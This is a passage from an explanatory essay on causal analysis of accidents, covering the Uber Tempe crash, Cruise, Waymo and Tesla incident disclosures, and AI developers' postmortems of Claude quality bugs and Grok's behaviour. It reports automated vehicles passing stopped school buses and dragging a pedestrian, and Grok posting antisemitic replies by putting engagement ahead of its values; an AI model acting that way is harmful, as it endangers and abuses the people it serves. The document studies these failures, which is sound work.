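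The SUV in the Tempe crash came with Volvo's pedestrian detection and automatic braking, but Uber switched these off during automated driving because Volvo's radars and its own could interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, Uber also went from two operators per vehicle to one, who did both jobs, which allowed it to run more vehicles. Both changes left the remaining operator as almost the last defence. A weakness of the model here is that it shows defences as separate slices. Removing the second operator also gave the first one more to do, so one decision made holes in two slices.

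Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects that accidents can happen when nothing is broken. The driving system in Tempe reported no faults during the trip. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), safety is a matter of control. Each level of an organisation directs the level below and gets information back, and an accident happens when this fails to keep the system within safe limits. Her method for investigating accidents, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), has five steps:

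1. Define the hazard and the safety limits that should have contained it, and list the events without judging them.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what was supposed to enforce those limits, and what information they received.
3. For each person, team or machine in it, establish what they should have done, what they did, and why this made sense given what they knew.
4. Look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes over time.
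5. Recommend improvements.

The third step is useful for analyzing the Tempe crash. Uber's engineers relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but their software did not alert her when one began. Supervisors had footage of her driving but usually reviewed footage only after someone reported a violation, and nobody had reported her. CAST is good at finding such gaps but less helpful for deciding which of them made a difference to a particular crash.

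Why-Because Analysis, which Peter Ladkin developed with colleagues at Bielefeld University, applies the but-for test repeatedly. The investigator starts from the accident, tests each candidate factor, and draws an arrow to the accident from each one that passes. The investigator then checks whether these factors together were enough to produce the accident. If they were not, at least one factor is missing. The investigator repeats both checks for each factor, working backwards, until the remaining facts need no further explanation for the purpose at hand.

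*Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* applies similar checks to a 1999 fire aboard the cargo ship Nanticoke. Fuel leaked from a filter and met a hot surface. Both were necessary for the fire, and together they were enough to cause it. But the hot surface could have been either of two engine parts, so the investigator has to keep both hypotheses open until tests favour one.

For Tempe, the first row of the graph might contain four factors: the woman was in the SUV's lane, the SUV was travelling at over 40 mph, the software did not brake in time, and the operator did not either. Each factor passes the first check, and the four together pass the second.

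The one-second delay is harder to place. Without it, the rule against hard braking in a hopeless case would have applied a second earlier, and the system would still only have sounded the alert and slowed gently. Without that rule but with the delay, hard braking would have begun 0.2 seconds before impact. Each rule alone was enough to prevent useful braking, as with the two conditions for passing the school bus under the "or" rule. Removing both would have helped only a little, because the software could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. The SUV was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, when the emergency began. After 1.2 seconds of increasing braking its speed would have been about

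$$19.3 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times 1.2^2 = 15.7 \text{ metres per second}$$

This is 35 mph, or slightly less because the SUV was already slowing for a turn. On this rough estimate, the delay and the braking rule made the impact somewhat worse, but the SUV would have crashed without them. By 1.2 seconds before impact, this software could no longer prevent the collision, and the decisive failure was its wrong predictions before then. The NTSB found that the braking design increased the risks of testing, but did not find that it caused this crash.

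### How the Tempe report does on the six tests

The NTSB report's account of the facts is excellent, with one weakness. Nobody tested the operator for alcohol or other drugs, and the NTSB ruled out impairment because a police specialist who examined her at the scene saw no grounds for a test.

It also handles contrasts well, because it compares the crash with what would have happened with an attentive operator, with Volvo's braking system switched on, and with later software. The evidence that these would have made a difference varies in strength. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its system on. The SUV missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a British research centre, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. Uber simulated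 the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Many things changed at once in that simulation, so it cannot show which change mattered.

The claim about safety culture is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe whether a better-managed Uber would have avoided the 2018 crash. Some evidence links the company's management to the crash convincingly. For instance, there is no sign that Uber had ever reviewed this operator's videos. Other evidence shows only that the company was careless in general. The NTSB cites Uber's failure to enforce its drug-testing policy, for example, but also found that impairment played no part in the crash.

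In its report, the NTSB considers rival causes, gives reasons for excluding fatigue, inexperience and mechanical defects, and identifies causes that people could change. But it gives no good explanation of why the system never labelled the woman a pedestrian. It first says this was because she was away from a crossing and the design did not allow for jaywalking. Elsewhere it says the software could predict a mid-road crossing for someone it had consistently labelled a pedestrian, so being away from a crossing cannot have ruled out the label. In its analysis, it says that identifying objects is hard for any such system, but that difficulty is always present, so it does not explain why the system failed that night.

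The report is only partly useful for prediction. It warns that other developers could still test in Arizona as Uber had, which implies that a similar crash could happen there. But it says only that Uber's new safety management "begins to address" the deficiencies, and hardly any future event could prove that wrong.

### Is there a root cause?

A *root cause* is an underlying cause whose removal should prevent recurrence. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* distinguishes root causes, which threaten future safety, from the causal factors of a single incident. Uber's safety culture is the closest thing to a root cause in the Tempe crash.

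Leveson and other critics argue that looking for a root cause makes investigators stop too early, because they can always ask what lies behind it, such as why Uber's managers put more vehicles on the road before hiring anyone to manage safety. The defenders' best reply is that people have to act somewhere, and it is better to fix a cause of many possible accidents than a cause of a single crash. Both sides can be right. Investigators can usefully claim that fixing a particular cause will prevent similar crashes, and they can check this against what happens later. They can't check in the same way whether it was the one real cause, and in Tempe that claim would be false, since several other changes would have saved the woman's life.

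The same problem affects the phrase "probable cause". The operator's inattention and the software's wrong predictions were both necessary for the crash, and no counterfactual test ranks one above the other. The NTSB's review of the research concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation, so her distraction was arguably the least surprising failure. Yet the probable cause statement lists it first, and many readers will remember only that. In the NTSB's defence, the next sentence covers the company's failings, and none of the six recommendations is addressed to operators. They went to Uber, Arizona, an association of state vehicle administrators and the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA. Annex 13 lets investigators list contributing factors without naming a cause, which seems better.

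Critics also suspect that investigators stop wherever a remedy is convenient. The formal finding names Arizona's transport department but not NHTSA, even though the NTSB calls NHTSA's process for assessing safety inadequate in the same report. But the NTSB also recommended that NHTSA make companies submit safety assessments and that it then evaluate them, and neither recommendation was convenient. NTSB recommendations are not binding, and the Board rated NHTSA's responses to both unacceptable, according to Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

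Hindsight can make warning signs look more obvious than they were. The NTSB's vice chairman wrote in a separate statement that the events in Tempe were predictable except for the exact time and place, which is easier to say after the crash. Investigators can limit this bias by asking what people knew beforehand. Uber had good reason to expect such a crossing before the crash, because its test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators routinely met jaywalkers, and its training prepared operators for them. In fairness to the operator, the NTSB did not assume that an attentive driver would have seen the woman as early as the radar detected her, because the SUV was still in a curve, where drivers don't usually look beyond their own lane.

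### What carries over to AI

Companies update their software after a crash, whereas a wrecked aircraft stays as it was. Uber was back on the road with altered software in December 2018, eleven months before the final report. The NTSB is investigating Waymo's driverless taxis for passing stopped school buses. Koopman argues that if this behaviour is new, the safe miles Waymo drove with earlier software did not predict it.

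Software is better evidence than wreckage in one respect, because engineers can copy it exactly. They could have replayed the last six seconds many times using the software version from the night of the crash and the recorded sensor data, changing one rule in each replay. The NTSB's report describes no such experiment. To run one, investigators need the right to secure a copy of the software before the company replaces it, much as Annex 13 gives them control of wreckage. The rules in the annex's 2024 edition apply to certain remotely piloted aircraft from November 26, 2026. For these aircraft, the evidence open to investigators extends beyond wreckage to the control station and the data link.

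AI systems also lack a standard recorder, whereas aviation rules specify what a flight recorder must store. The detailed record in Tempe exists because Uber was developing the system and wanted the data. Uber supplied that data to the investigators and played it back for them. Volvo's recorders allowed an independent check of the SUV's speed but not of the labels, which only Uber's system had stored. Standard recorders would help, but someone would first have to decide what an AI system should record.

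Learned behaviour is harder to explain, and nearly all of a language model's behaviour is learned. In the Tempe case, the NTSB gave a good explanation of the rules people had written, such as discarding old positions, waiting one second, and not braking hard when doing so could not prevent a crash. It could not explain the label, which is the kind of output that usually comes from a trained network.

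The NTSB replied that developers should expect such errors and add defences that make them survivable. This is sound advice, and it means that investigators can often prevent a repeat without knowing what happened inside the network. However, such defences do not show how often the network makes the error or whether retraining has fixed it. Uber's newer software labelled the pedestrian correctly in a simulation of this crash, but that is little evidence of whether it would correctly label other people pushing bicycles across dark roads.

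## What do self-driving companies disclose after an incident?

The NTSB took twenty months to explain the crash in Tempe. A company whose driverless vehicle has hit someone often makes a statement within days, and the public may have little other information for months. These statements mix four kinds of sentence: descriptions of what happened, explanations of the cause, claims that events would have gone differently under other conditions, and defences of the company. Sorting them is useful because a sentence that defends the company can be true without explaining the incident.

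### The standard crash narrative

US companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A report has entries for details including the vehicle's speed, any injuries and whether the automated driving system was in control, as in the 2024 example reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. The company also writes a short narrative.

The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* contains a typical narrative from September 2026. At 3:46 a.m., a Waymo vehicle was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane when a passenger car moved into the lane behind it and hit its rear. The automated system was driving, the vehicle was damaged, and a passenger alleged a moderate injury. The public version hides the day and the street names, and Waymo adds that it may supplement or correct the report.

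This narrative only describes what happened. That is nearly enough for this crash, since a vehicle stopped at a red light could have done little to avoid being hit from behind. But a company could describe a vehicle driving past a school bus in the same way, giving the time, lane and speed but omitting the software computations that led the vehicle to pass. The company also chooses where the narrative ends, which mattered a great deal in San Francisco in 2023.

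### Cruise's account ended at the impact

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first public statement said that a collision with another driver's car had put the woman in front of the taxi, and that the taxi had "braked aggressively". This was accurate, but it left out that the taxi had dragged her. Cruise's staff learned of the dragging within hours, but the company kept giving journalists the original statement.

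Cruise met regulators the day after one of its driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the whole video but that poor internet connections had probably interfered in some meetings. It also found that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

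By omitting part of the description, Cruise also hid the question of why the taxi moved again after hitting the woman. The other driver's collision explains the impact but not that movement. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, for which its programmed response was to pull over. The taxi should have stayed where it was. Cruise gave the same cause when it recalled 950 vehicles that November. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise paid for both the Exponent and Quinn Emanuel investigations and so had some influence over what they covered, but both found fault. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, although it did not conclude that staff had set out to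 deceive regulators.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 the company paid $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator and $1.5 million to NHTSA, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December. The penalties concerned what Cruise had told the authorities, so they give companies much more reason to describe events completely than to explain them.

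### Waymo's two explanations for passing school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has given more causes than Cruise did. In September 2025, its vehicles began to attract attention for passing stopped school buses. The table sorts the company's statements since then.

| Date | Waymo's statement, in substance | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The vehicle came from an angle where the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible | cause |
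| October 2025 | It kept a safe distance from the children | defence |
| December 2025 | Vehicles stopped or slowed for a bus, then went on too early | description |
| December 2025 | After a change in how it predicted others' behaviour, the software wrongly concluded that the vehicle was in the way | cause |
| December 2025 | This happened only from the August software release onwards | implied counterfactual |
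| December 2025 | No collisions occurred | defence |
| January 2026 | Waymo is safer around school buses than human drivers | defence |
| November 2026 | Waymo has received no citations since March | defence |

The October statement, which The Washington Times (2025) reprinted, concerned an incident in Atlanta on September 22. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes it in more detail. The vehicle came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, past an extended safety arm and close to students who were getting off, and continued down the left side past the extended stop sign. A bad viewing angle could explain why the vehicle set off, but it explains less well why the vehicle kept going once it had rounded the front of the bus. It also doesn't address the students being there, and Waymo did not immediately answer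 when a reporter asked whether the vehicle could see them, according to *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*.

Waymo's December explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), is much better. The recall covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's software includes features meant to keep its vehicles from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted what others on the road intended to do. After that, a vehicle waiting for a school bus would sometimes compute that it was holding the bus up, and would drive on to get out of the way. Waymo's evidence is that software versions before the August release had the same features but did not show this behaviour.

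This account covers what should have happened, a factor that affected the outcome, and something Waymo could change. The form's "Description of the cause" box is empty, and the cause appears in the description of the defect instead.

The filing also contains a timeline, which shows that Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October 2025. Waymo did not file the recall until December 10. Between those dates, the Austin school district complained, and a NHTSA official wrote to ask whether Waymo had a fix and would file a recall for it (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

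### What the failed fix says about the explanation

A company that recalls a product to stop a failure implies that the change would have prevented it. Waymo updated its vehicles between November 5 and November 17, 2025, so that the software would no longer prioritize getting out of the way over waiting for a school bus. When it announced the recall, the company said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Later events could prove that prediction wrong.

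The first apparent counterexamples to Waymo's explanation are weak. Austin Independent School District's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo's lawyers dated November 20, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after November 5, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. But by Waymo's timeline the rollout had only begun that day, so some of the vehicles in those five violations may still have been running the old software. If so, those violations don't contradict the explanation, though Waymo's assurance was premature.

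Later incidents are harder to dismiss. The district reported another on December 1, according to the AI Incident Database, and two more followed in January. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not yet found that the remedy failed.

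The incidents continued after the update, so at least one of four things must be true: Waymo identified the wrong cause, it identified a cause of only some incidents, the update did not remove the cause, or later software introduced a new one. The vehicles' records could help separate these possibilities. If a vehicle that passed a bus in January had computed that it was blocking the bus, the update failed; otherwise, that incident had another cause.

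The public evidence favours the second possibility, that the recall dealt with one cause among several. Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour it described, while Austin alone had recorded 19 violations. The remaining violations may have had a different cause, or may not have led to a citation by then. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the vehicle never visibly stops or slows, so those incidents don't fit an account of vehicles that stopped and then moved on too soon. He is a severe critic of the company and cannot tell from a video what the software computed, but anyone can check whether a vehicle slowed down. A commentator more sympathetic to Waymo, quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, said that people were reporting different situations as if they were the same. He also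 said that a fleet with patched software "shouldn't repeat the same error twice". If he is right that the situations differ, we shouldn't expect a patch for one to fix the others.

The Austin figures point the same way. The district counted about 1.5 violations a week up to November 20. By January 23 its total had risen from 19 to 23, according to Education Week (2026). Allowing three weeks for holidays, that is four more in about six school weeks, or 0.7 a week. If nothing else had changed, the update would have removed a cause of roughly half the violations:

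$$1 - \frac{0.7}{1.5} \approx 0.5$$

This is a very rough estimate from a handful of events. Waymo's update also included other "enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, so even a complete success would not have shown which change was responsible.

Incidents could have become rarer after the fix even though NHTSA says most of them came after it. Only about two months passed between the wide release of the faulty software in mid-September and the end of the fix's rollout, and the period after that was much longer. Incident rates for the two periods would show whether incidents became rarer, but NHTSA treats the totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

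Waymo responded to the new inquiry by saying it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations could mean its cars are committing fewer violations, but it could also mean that no one recorded the violations or issued tickets, or that schools were closed for much of the summer. Waymo didn't say what the improvements were, so its statement offers no new explanation to test.

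The comparison with human drivers has similar problems. Waymo's safety chief said in January that the company was confident of being "superior to human drivers" around school buses (Education Week (2026)). Koopman replies that Austin's roughly 200 Waymo vehicles had 24 violations, or 12 per 100 vehicles, against about 1 per 100 for human drivers. His comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi is on the road for much more of the day than a private car and so meets more buses. A fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a stopped bus, but even that wouldn't explain why the vehicles passed the buses.

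Waymo claims less in some of its other recalls. In 2026 it recalled vehicles that might drive into standing water on faster roads. It had no final remedy yet, so it restricted where and in what weather the vehicles could operate (NHTSA 2026). It also restricted freeway driving after vehicles entered closed construction zones, according to an NHTSA recall notice. Such a restriction can work even if nobody understands the failure, because a vehicle that stays off flooded roads cannot drive into the water. The Austin district had asked Waymo for a similar restriction, to keep its vehicles off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off students. Waymo refused, so the children's safety depended on its explanation being right.

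### Why "human error" is not enough

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the best-documented incident of the series, which happened in Austin on January 12, 2026. An unoccupied Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for an oncoming school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop signs. Three cars then passed the bus in the opposite direction. The Waymo vehicle sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove past the bus, followed by one more car.

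The NTSB published this as preliminary information and said it had not yet determined the probable cause. Two days later, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). Reuters went beyond the facts to a lesser degree in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, where Shepardson (2026) wrote that the passing cars "prompted" the vehicle to ask for help. The NTSB gives only the order of events. The passing cars may have influenced the software, or the software may have asked for help because it could not interpret the lights. Engineers could find out by replaying the recorded data with the other cars removed.

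The assistant's answer was very probably a cause, because the vehicle had been waiting and moved after the "No". But the answer explains only why the vehicle moved then instead of waiting longer. It doesn't explain why the software needed to query the assistant about whether the signals were active when it had already stopped for the bus, or why the assistant answered wrongly. The assistant may have been careless, seen a blurred or delayed picture, or taken "active signals" to mean something else.

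The assistant's mistaken "No" was also apparently enough to send the vehicle past two extended stop signs. The NTSB has not published how the software combined its own reading of the scene with the assistant's answer, so outsiders can't tell whether a "Yes" would have kept the vehicle waiting indefinitely, or whether any other safeguard could have overridden the "No".

Other companies describe designs in which a human's advice is not supposed to be decisive. Interiano (2026) wrote to a US senator, in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a remote assistant's suggestion only if they can do so safely. When an assistant makes an error, Aurora investigates the cause and may change its tools or procedures. An explanation of Waymo's Austin incident has to include the software, because either a similar safety check failed or the lack of one contributed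 to the incident.

NHTSA had already asked Waymo about this on December 3, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked what part remote assistants played near school buses, what criteria they and the software used for going ahead, and how Waymo designed changes to the assistants' interface. The answers were due on January 20, eight days after the incident.

The incident also doesn't fit the recall's explanation very well. The recall concerned software that computed that a vehicle was blocking a bus, but the question to the assistant suggests uncertainty about the lights. So does Waymo's later work with the school district to test how its vehicles respond to different lighting patterns. The incidents may have had two unrelated causes, or both may have come from an underlying problem in how the software interprets a stopped school bus. The NTSB was still investigating in November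 2026. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months from January.

### The modelled human driver in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car queuing at a stop sign and ran across the street in front of it, from behind a large SUV. The Waymo vehicle, which had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone. A 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact.

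Waymo published its own account, which School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* quotes at length. Waymo said that the girl came suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and that the vehicle detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also made a counterfactual claim that "a fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, and called this a demonstration of its system's safety benefit.

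If Waymo's figures are right, the benefit is considerable. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so a collision at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. The NTSB confirmed the 17 mph figure, but its preliminary account includes neither the speed at impact nor a comparison with a human driver.

The counterfactual is also narrow. It explains why the vehicle hit the girl at 6 mph rather than 14 (apparently, it began braking sooner than a person could), but not why it hit her at all. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) states that the agency will investigate whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with children and double-parked cars around. A careful human driver might have reacted more slowly than the Waymo vehicle but also approached more slowly. Waymo's comparison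 puts the human "in this same situation", which seems to mean driving at the same speed as the Waymo vehicle when the girl appears.

Waymo's own numbers allow a rough test of how much the approach speed mattered. Under constant braking, the square of a vehicle's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Between the start of braking and the impact, this vehicle went from 17 mph to at most 6. The highest speed from which it could have stopped completely in that distance is therefore about

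$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9 \text{ mph}$$

So a vehicle travelling at 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet earlier, would have stopped just short of the girl if it had braked equally hard from the same point. This is only an estimate, because real braking is not constant and a slower vehicle would have been somewhere else when she ran out. The vehicle's speed of 17 mph was also legal there. But it might not have hit her if it had been travelling 2 mph slower, and Waymo left this out of its comparison with a human driver.

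Waymo may have explained more in private. NHTSA asked the company for the causal and contributing factors, its assessment of the incident and a brief explanation of the system's decisions. The public copy of Waymo's reply shows these questions without the answers. The NTSB has not yet announced a probable cause.

### A better description in Katy

In the other cases, the public had a description of the incident but no cause. After a fatal crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, the public had a cause, but it turned out to be based on a faulty description. A Tesla Model 3 left a residential street at more than 70 mph and went through the brick wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), had been on. The software requires a driver who is ready to take over at any time.

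About a month later, the NTSB reported that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame* (2026). The driver may have been truthful about switching the software on, but the finding contradicted the natural conclusion that the software had accelerated the car.

A record of one pedal was enough for this, without a theory of causation or an experiment on the software. That is a good reason to collect detailed descriptions before looking for causes. It also shows why a company should not have to accept a causal claim just because a driver made it first.

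The new description still leaves much of the crash unexplained. The driver may have mistaken the accelerator for the brake, fallen ill or acted deliberately, and each would call for a different remedy. Something the software did beforehand may have led him to press a pedal. An investigator could also ask why the car allowed full acceleration on a residential street. The headline's "wasn't to blame" is a fair first reading of the evidence about the Katy crash, which NHTSA was investigating in July. It doesn't apply to the 58 incidents, under a separate NHTSA investigation, in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the software.

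### Why companies keep it short

Companies have some good reasons to publish little, and one is litigation. In its letter, the Austin district demanded that Waymo stop operating during certain hours and warned that it was considering every legal remedy. A company that names its own software as the cause of an incident makes its opponent's case easier. Lawyers therefore prefer to describe what happened without diagnosing the cause, though the legal risk doesn't excuse leaving out facts, as Cruise discovered.

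Companies also cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold details. Interiano called the operational details of Aurora's remote assistance "highly sensitive proprietary commercial information" and offered a private briefing instead. May Mobility, another self-driving company, told the same senator that figures on how often its vehicles ask for help could mislead, because companies don't measure this in a standard way. Both points are reasonable. But the senator had also asked for every crash or near miss that remote assistance had helped cause. Aurora replied that its assistants only give advice and do not operate the trucks. It didn't list any events or say there had been none. Advice can be a cause, as the "No" in Austin shows, so Aurora's reply avoids the question without protecting any trade secret. Waymo's recall filing is evidence that companies can disclose more, since it explains a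 software defect in two paragraphs without revealing any code.

Companies also say, correctly, that early information is often wrong. Cruise issued its first statement before its staff understood that the taxi had dragged the woman. The omission was honest until staff learned of the dragging and Cruise left the statement unchanged. A company could instead say which facts it has confirmed, decline to name a cause yet, and give a date for an update.

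That would also mean holding back early claims that favour the company. Waymo published its 14 mph figure while two federal investigations were open. In the first weeks, a modelled counterfactual is no more certain than a cause, and it depends just as much on the company's private data. If Waymo can publish the result, it can also publish the approach speed and reaction time it assumed for the human driver, and its model's prediction for a vehicle that had been going 15 mph.

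## What do AI developers' postmortems explain?

When a chatbot misbehaves, its developer often publishes a *postmortem*, a written review of the failure, its causes and the fixes. AI developers took the practice from engineers who run large online services and write postmortems after serious outages. In the 2010s companies such as Google and Etsy popularised a blameless version, borrowed from aviation and medicine, in which reviewers ask what allowed a mistake to take down the service and don't punish whoever made it.

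OpenAI (2026) used the standard template after an outage on July 25, 2026. It gave the times (two periods, of 51 and 34 minutes), the impact (errors in ChatGPT and other products) and the root cause (an incompatible configuration update that disrupted a service that handles logins). Anyone who writes in this format assumes that the service worked until someone changed something, that engineers can find the change, and that undoing it will restore the service. These assumptions are usually right for outages. If engineers undo a change, touch nothing else, and the errors stop minutes later, that is good evidence that the change caused the errors.

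AI developers now write postmortems for bad answers as well as for outages. How well a postmortem explains bad answers depends mostly on whether the fault is in ordinary software, the model's instructions or its weights.

### Three bugs that looked like one

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Three separate faults in the software and servers that run the models caused the problem, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The effects in the table come partly from The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

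| Fault | Effect | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, with 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| Wrong setting on some servers | Odd characters or broken code in answers | Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 |
| Bug in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for a chip | Poorer choices among the likeliest next tokens | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

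In its incident notices, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. On September 9 it announced that it had fixed two bugs and was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Its full postmortem, published on September 17, described three. Anthropic explained that each bug had produced different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to any single cause. An engineer who stopped after finding the routing error could have correctly explained many of Sonnet 4's bad answers, but would have been wrong to blame that error for Haiku 3.5's.

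The postmortem format suits this kind of failure, in which the model's weights were fine and engineers could correct the few pieces of code or configuration that were wrong. After deploying the fixes, Anthropic reported on September 12 that it saw no ongoing problems.

The 16% figure is the share of requests that the routing error affected in one hour. Those requests may not all have received bad answers, and some that did might have received them even without the error, just as some vehicles would have passed the school bus even without a low sun. A user who got one bad answer on August 31 therefore can't tell from the 16% whether the routing error caused it.

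Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems, and promised more sensitive evaluations, which are tests of the quality of a model's output. Mike Hearn, a commenter whom InfoQ quotes, thought this was the wrong lesson. He pointed out that the published test for the compiler bug only prints its results, and that the company seemed to have no unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code against a known right answer. A unit test for the compiler could have caught that bug before any user saw it, but would not have found the routing error, so a broader check on the model's answers seems worthwhile too.

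### The same problem in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic explained another wave of complaints, this time about its coding agent, Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it again traced them to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default for reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much reasoning text the model writes before it acts. This made replies faster, but users found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on April 7. On March 26 it began deleting old reasoning text from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software should have done this once per idle session, but a bug made it repeat the deletion at every later turn, so the model kept working without the record of why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 it added an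 instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100, and withdrew it four days later.

Anthropic had different evidence for each change. For the length limits, engineers used *ablation*, removing one part at a time and measuring the effect. They removed lines from the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, and ran a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop in performance for two models. For the deletion bug, engineers could read the faulty logic in the code and see that it would cause the forgetfulness and repetition users had described. The evidence against the lower effort setting is mainly users' complaints, because the company's own tests had found only a slight loss of intelligence.

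So Anthropic had reason to think that each change could make Claude Code worse, but it didn't estimate how many of the complaints each one had produced. In an outside audit reported by InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from researching code first towards editing it straight away, with measurably less reasoning. The lower effort setting and the deletion bug could both produce that pattern, which makes their effects hard to separate. Splitting such records at March 26, and by whether a session had sat idle for an hour, would help.

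Anthropic also investigated why its safeguards had missed the deletion bug. Staff often used different versions of the product than the public did, and two unrelated internal experiments had made the bug harder to reproduce. The company then reran its automated code review on the faulty change. Opus 4.7, its newest model at the time, found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The rerun was a counterfactual test of a safeguard, much like Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash with its own braking system switched on.

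### Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI published an explanation that Friday, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 accidentally brought a set of old instructions back into use, and they stayed live for 16 hours.

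xAI found the cause by ablation, and named three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to echo hate speech already present in a thread.

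Ablation suits instructions well because engineers can delete a sentence, change nothing else and rerun the system on the same posts. But xAI's explanation gives no rates, so readers can't tell whether each line did damage alone or only in combination with the others. Echoing also poorly explains the posts containing Nazi references that, according to Engadget, nobody had prompted.

Another possible cause is a change xAI made to Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend. The new line said that Grok should not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). It isn't among the three lines xAI named. The two changes came only days apart, so their timing doesn't show which was responsible. If the ablations ruled out the published line, xAI could have strengthened its explanation by saying so.

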